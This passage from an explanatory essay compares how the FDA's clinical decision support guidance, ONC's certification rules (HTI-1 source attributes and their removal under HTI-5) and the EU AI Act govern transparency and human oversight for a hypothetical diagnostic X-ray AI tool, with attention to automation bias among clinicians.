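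The manufacturer would therefore normally need the FDA's authorisation to sell the tool. For common types of radiology software, FDA regulations require labelling that covers the intended patients, known limitations and test results. The hospital would receive this information in the product's documentation, and the FDA publishes summaries of many of its decisions. Mr Novak's doctor could look up the tool's error rates there, but the manufacturer would not generally have to display them next to the word "suspicious".

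The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that was stricter about the third condition. Under that version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally did not qualify, partly because the FDA thought people were more likely to over-rely on a single answer (automation bias). According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the new version keeps the four conditions but introduces enforcement discretion for single recommendations, meaning the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

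Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision does not fundamentally change the FDA's approach. It does give developers part of what they wanted. The CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the older guidance, and the agency refused in January 2025. A year later, as the National Law Review points out, the agency relaxed some of the positions it had defended in that refusal. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

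The evidence that lists of possible diagnoses protect clinicians from automation bias is weak. The experiment by Spitzer's team does not support a rule that favours lists, since radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 far more often when it was at the top of a list than when it was the only one given.

The same experiment raises doubts about the fourth condition, because step-by-step reasons did not seem to help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. The exemption relies on the clinician's ability to check the software's advice instead of on FDA review, but clinicians who can check the advice may still miss its mistakes.

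### The source attributes rule and its removal

Another American rule covered predictive tools in electronic health records, whether or not they were medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies software for these records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals used certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

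Since January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", or facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them as covering who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its test results, and the plans for maintaining it. The list is similar to a Model Facts label but more detailed. Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks.

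Developers could keep all of this off the main screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the requirement that a plain-language description be available "via direct display, drill down, or link out". A developer could comply by putting a link in a menu.

Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says the rule might cover, for example, a tool that predicts whether an image contains a malignant tumour. Whether it covered the invented X-ray tool would depend on who supplied it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied to any predictive tool that a developer supplied as part of its certified software, even if another company had built it. If the hospital had bought the X-ray tool separately from an imaging company, the rule would not have required source attributes for it, so two doctors could see the same word on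 the screen but have different rights to information about it.

This requirement will end on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of a December 2025 proposal, said it wanted to "fully remove" what it called the AI model card requirements. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, instead of the 34 ONC had proposed. But it still removes every source attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage predictive tools' risks, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports.

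### The dispute over removing the requirement

ONC's reasons include developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health records software, welcomed the final rule in general terms and expected several of its changes to help developers and providers.

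The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels and argued that the cards can show when a tool may produce biased or incorrect results.

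The developers' claim about low use is plausible, given what the Dutch clinicians said about their lack of time, but low use is weak evidence that the information was useless. Clinicians may not have opened it because it was behind a link, and the developers who reported the low use were also the ones who had to provide the information. More importantly, the information can also help a hospital committee choosing between two X-ray tools. The committee can compare their test results once, on behalf of every doctor who will later use the one it picks. Counting clinicians' clicks would not measure that benefit.

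Developers can still publish source attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this more easily than a small rural hospital, which may also lack the staff to test a tool on its own patients. ONC may address AI oversight again in a later rule, but Legal 500 says it is unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

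### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* (usually the company that develops a system) and the *deployer* (the organisation that uses it). The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The X-ray tool would qualify, because software that supports diagnosis generally needs such an assessment.

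An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The second group includes medical devices, so the August 2028 date applies to the X-ray tool. Until then, the manufacturer must still follow EU device law, which requires instructions covering a device's purpose, intended patients, performance and risks. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the group to which the high-risk duties apply directly. If the EU adopts that proposal, the duties would apply to devices only through further rules under device law.

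Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it unsafe and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must include the system's performance for particular groups of people and information about the training data.

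For the X-ray tool, these instructions would go to the hospital, and Mr Novak's doctor would benefit only if the hospital passed them on. They would contain much the same facts as a Model Facts label. Article 13 could require more, because it also covers the system's design. A regulator might decide that a doctor cannot properly interpret the word "suspicious" alone and that the tool should show a score or mark a region. But the Act does not prescribe a particular display, and the manufacturer could argue that clear instructions are enough. Patients would not gain a right to an explanation, since the Act's provision on explaining individual decisions covers only the separately listed uses.

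Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since flawed recommendations led even the AI-trained physicians in the first Pakistani trial to make worse diagnoses. The power to override a system is also unlikely to be enough. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes a comparable protection in California, where a law requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use AI. Such laws can protect a doctor who disagrees with the X-ray tool, but she still needs a way to work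 out whether it is wrong about Mr Novak. She could examine the X-ray again or ask for a CT scan, but the hospital would have to give her time.
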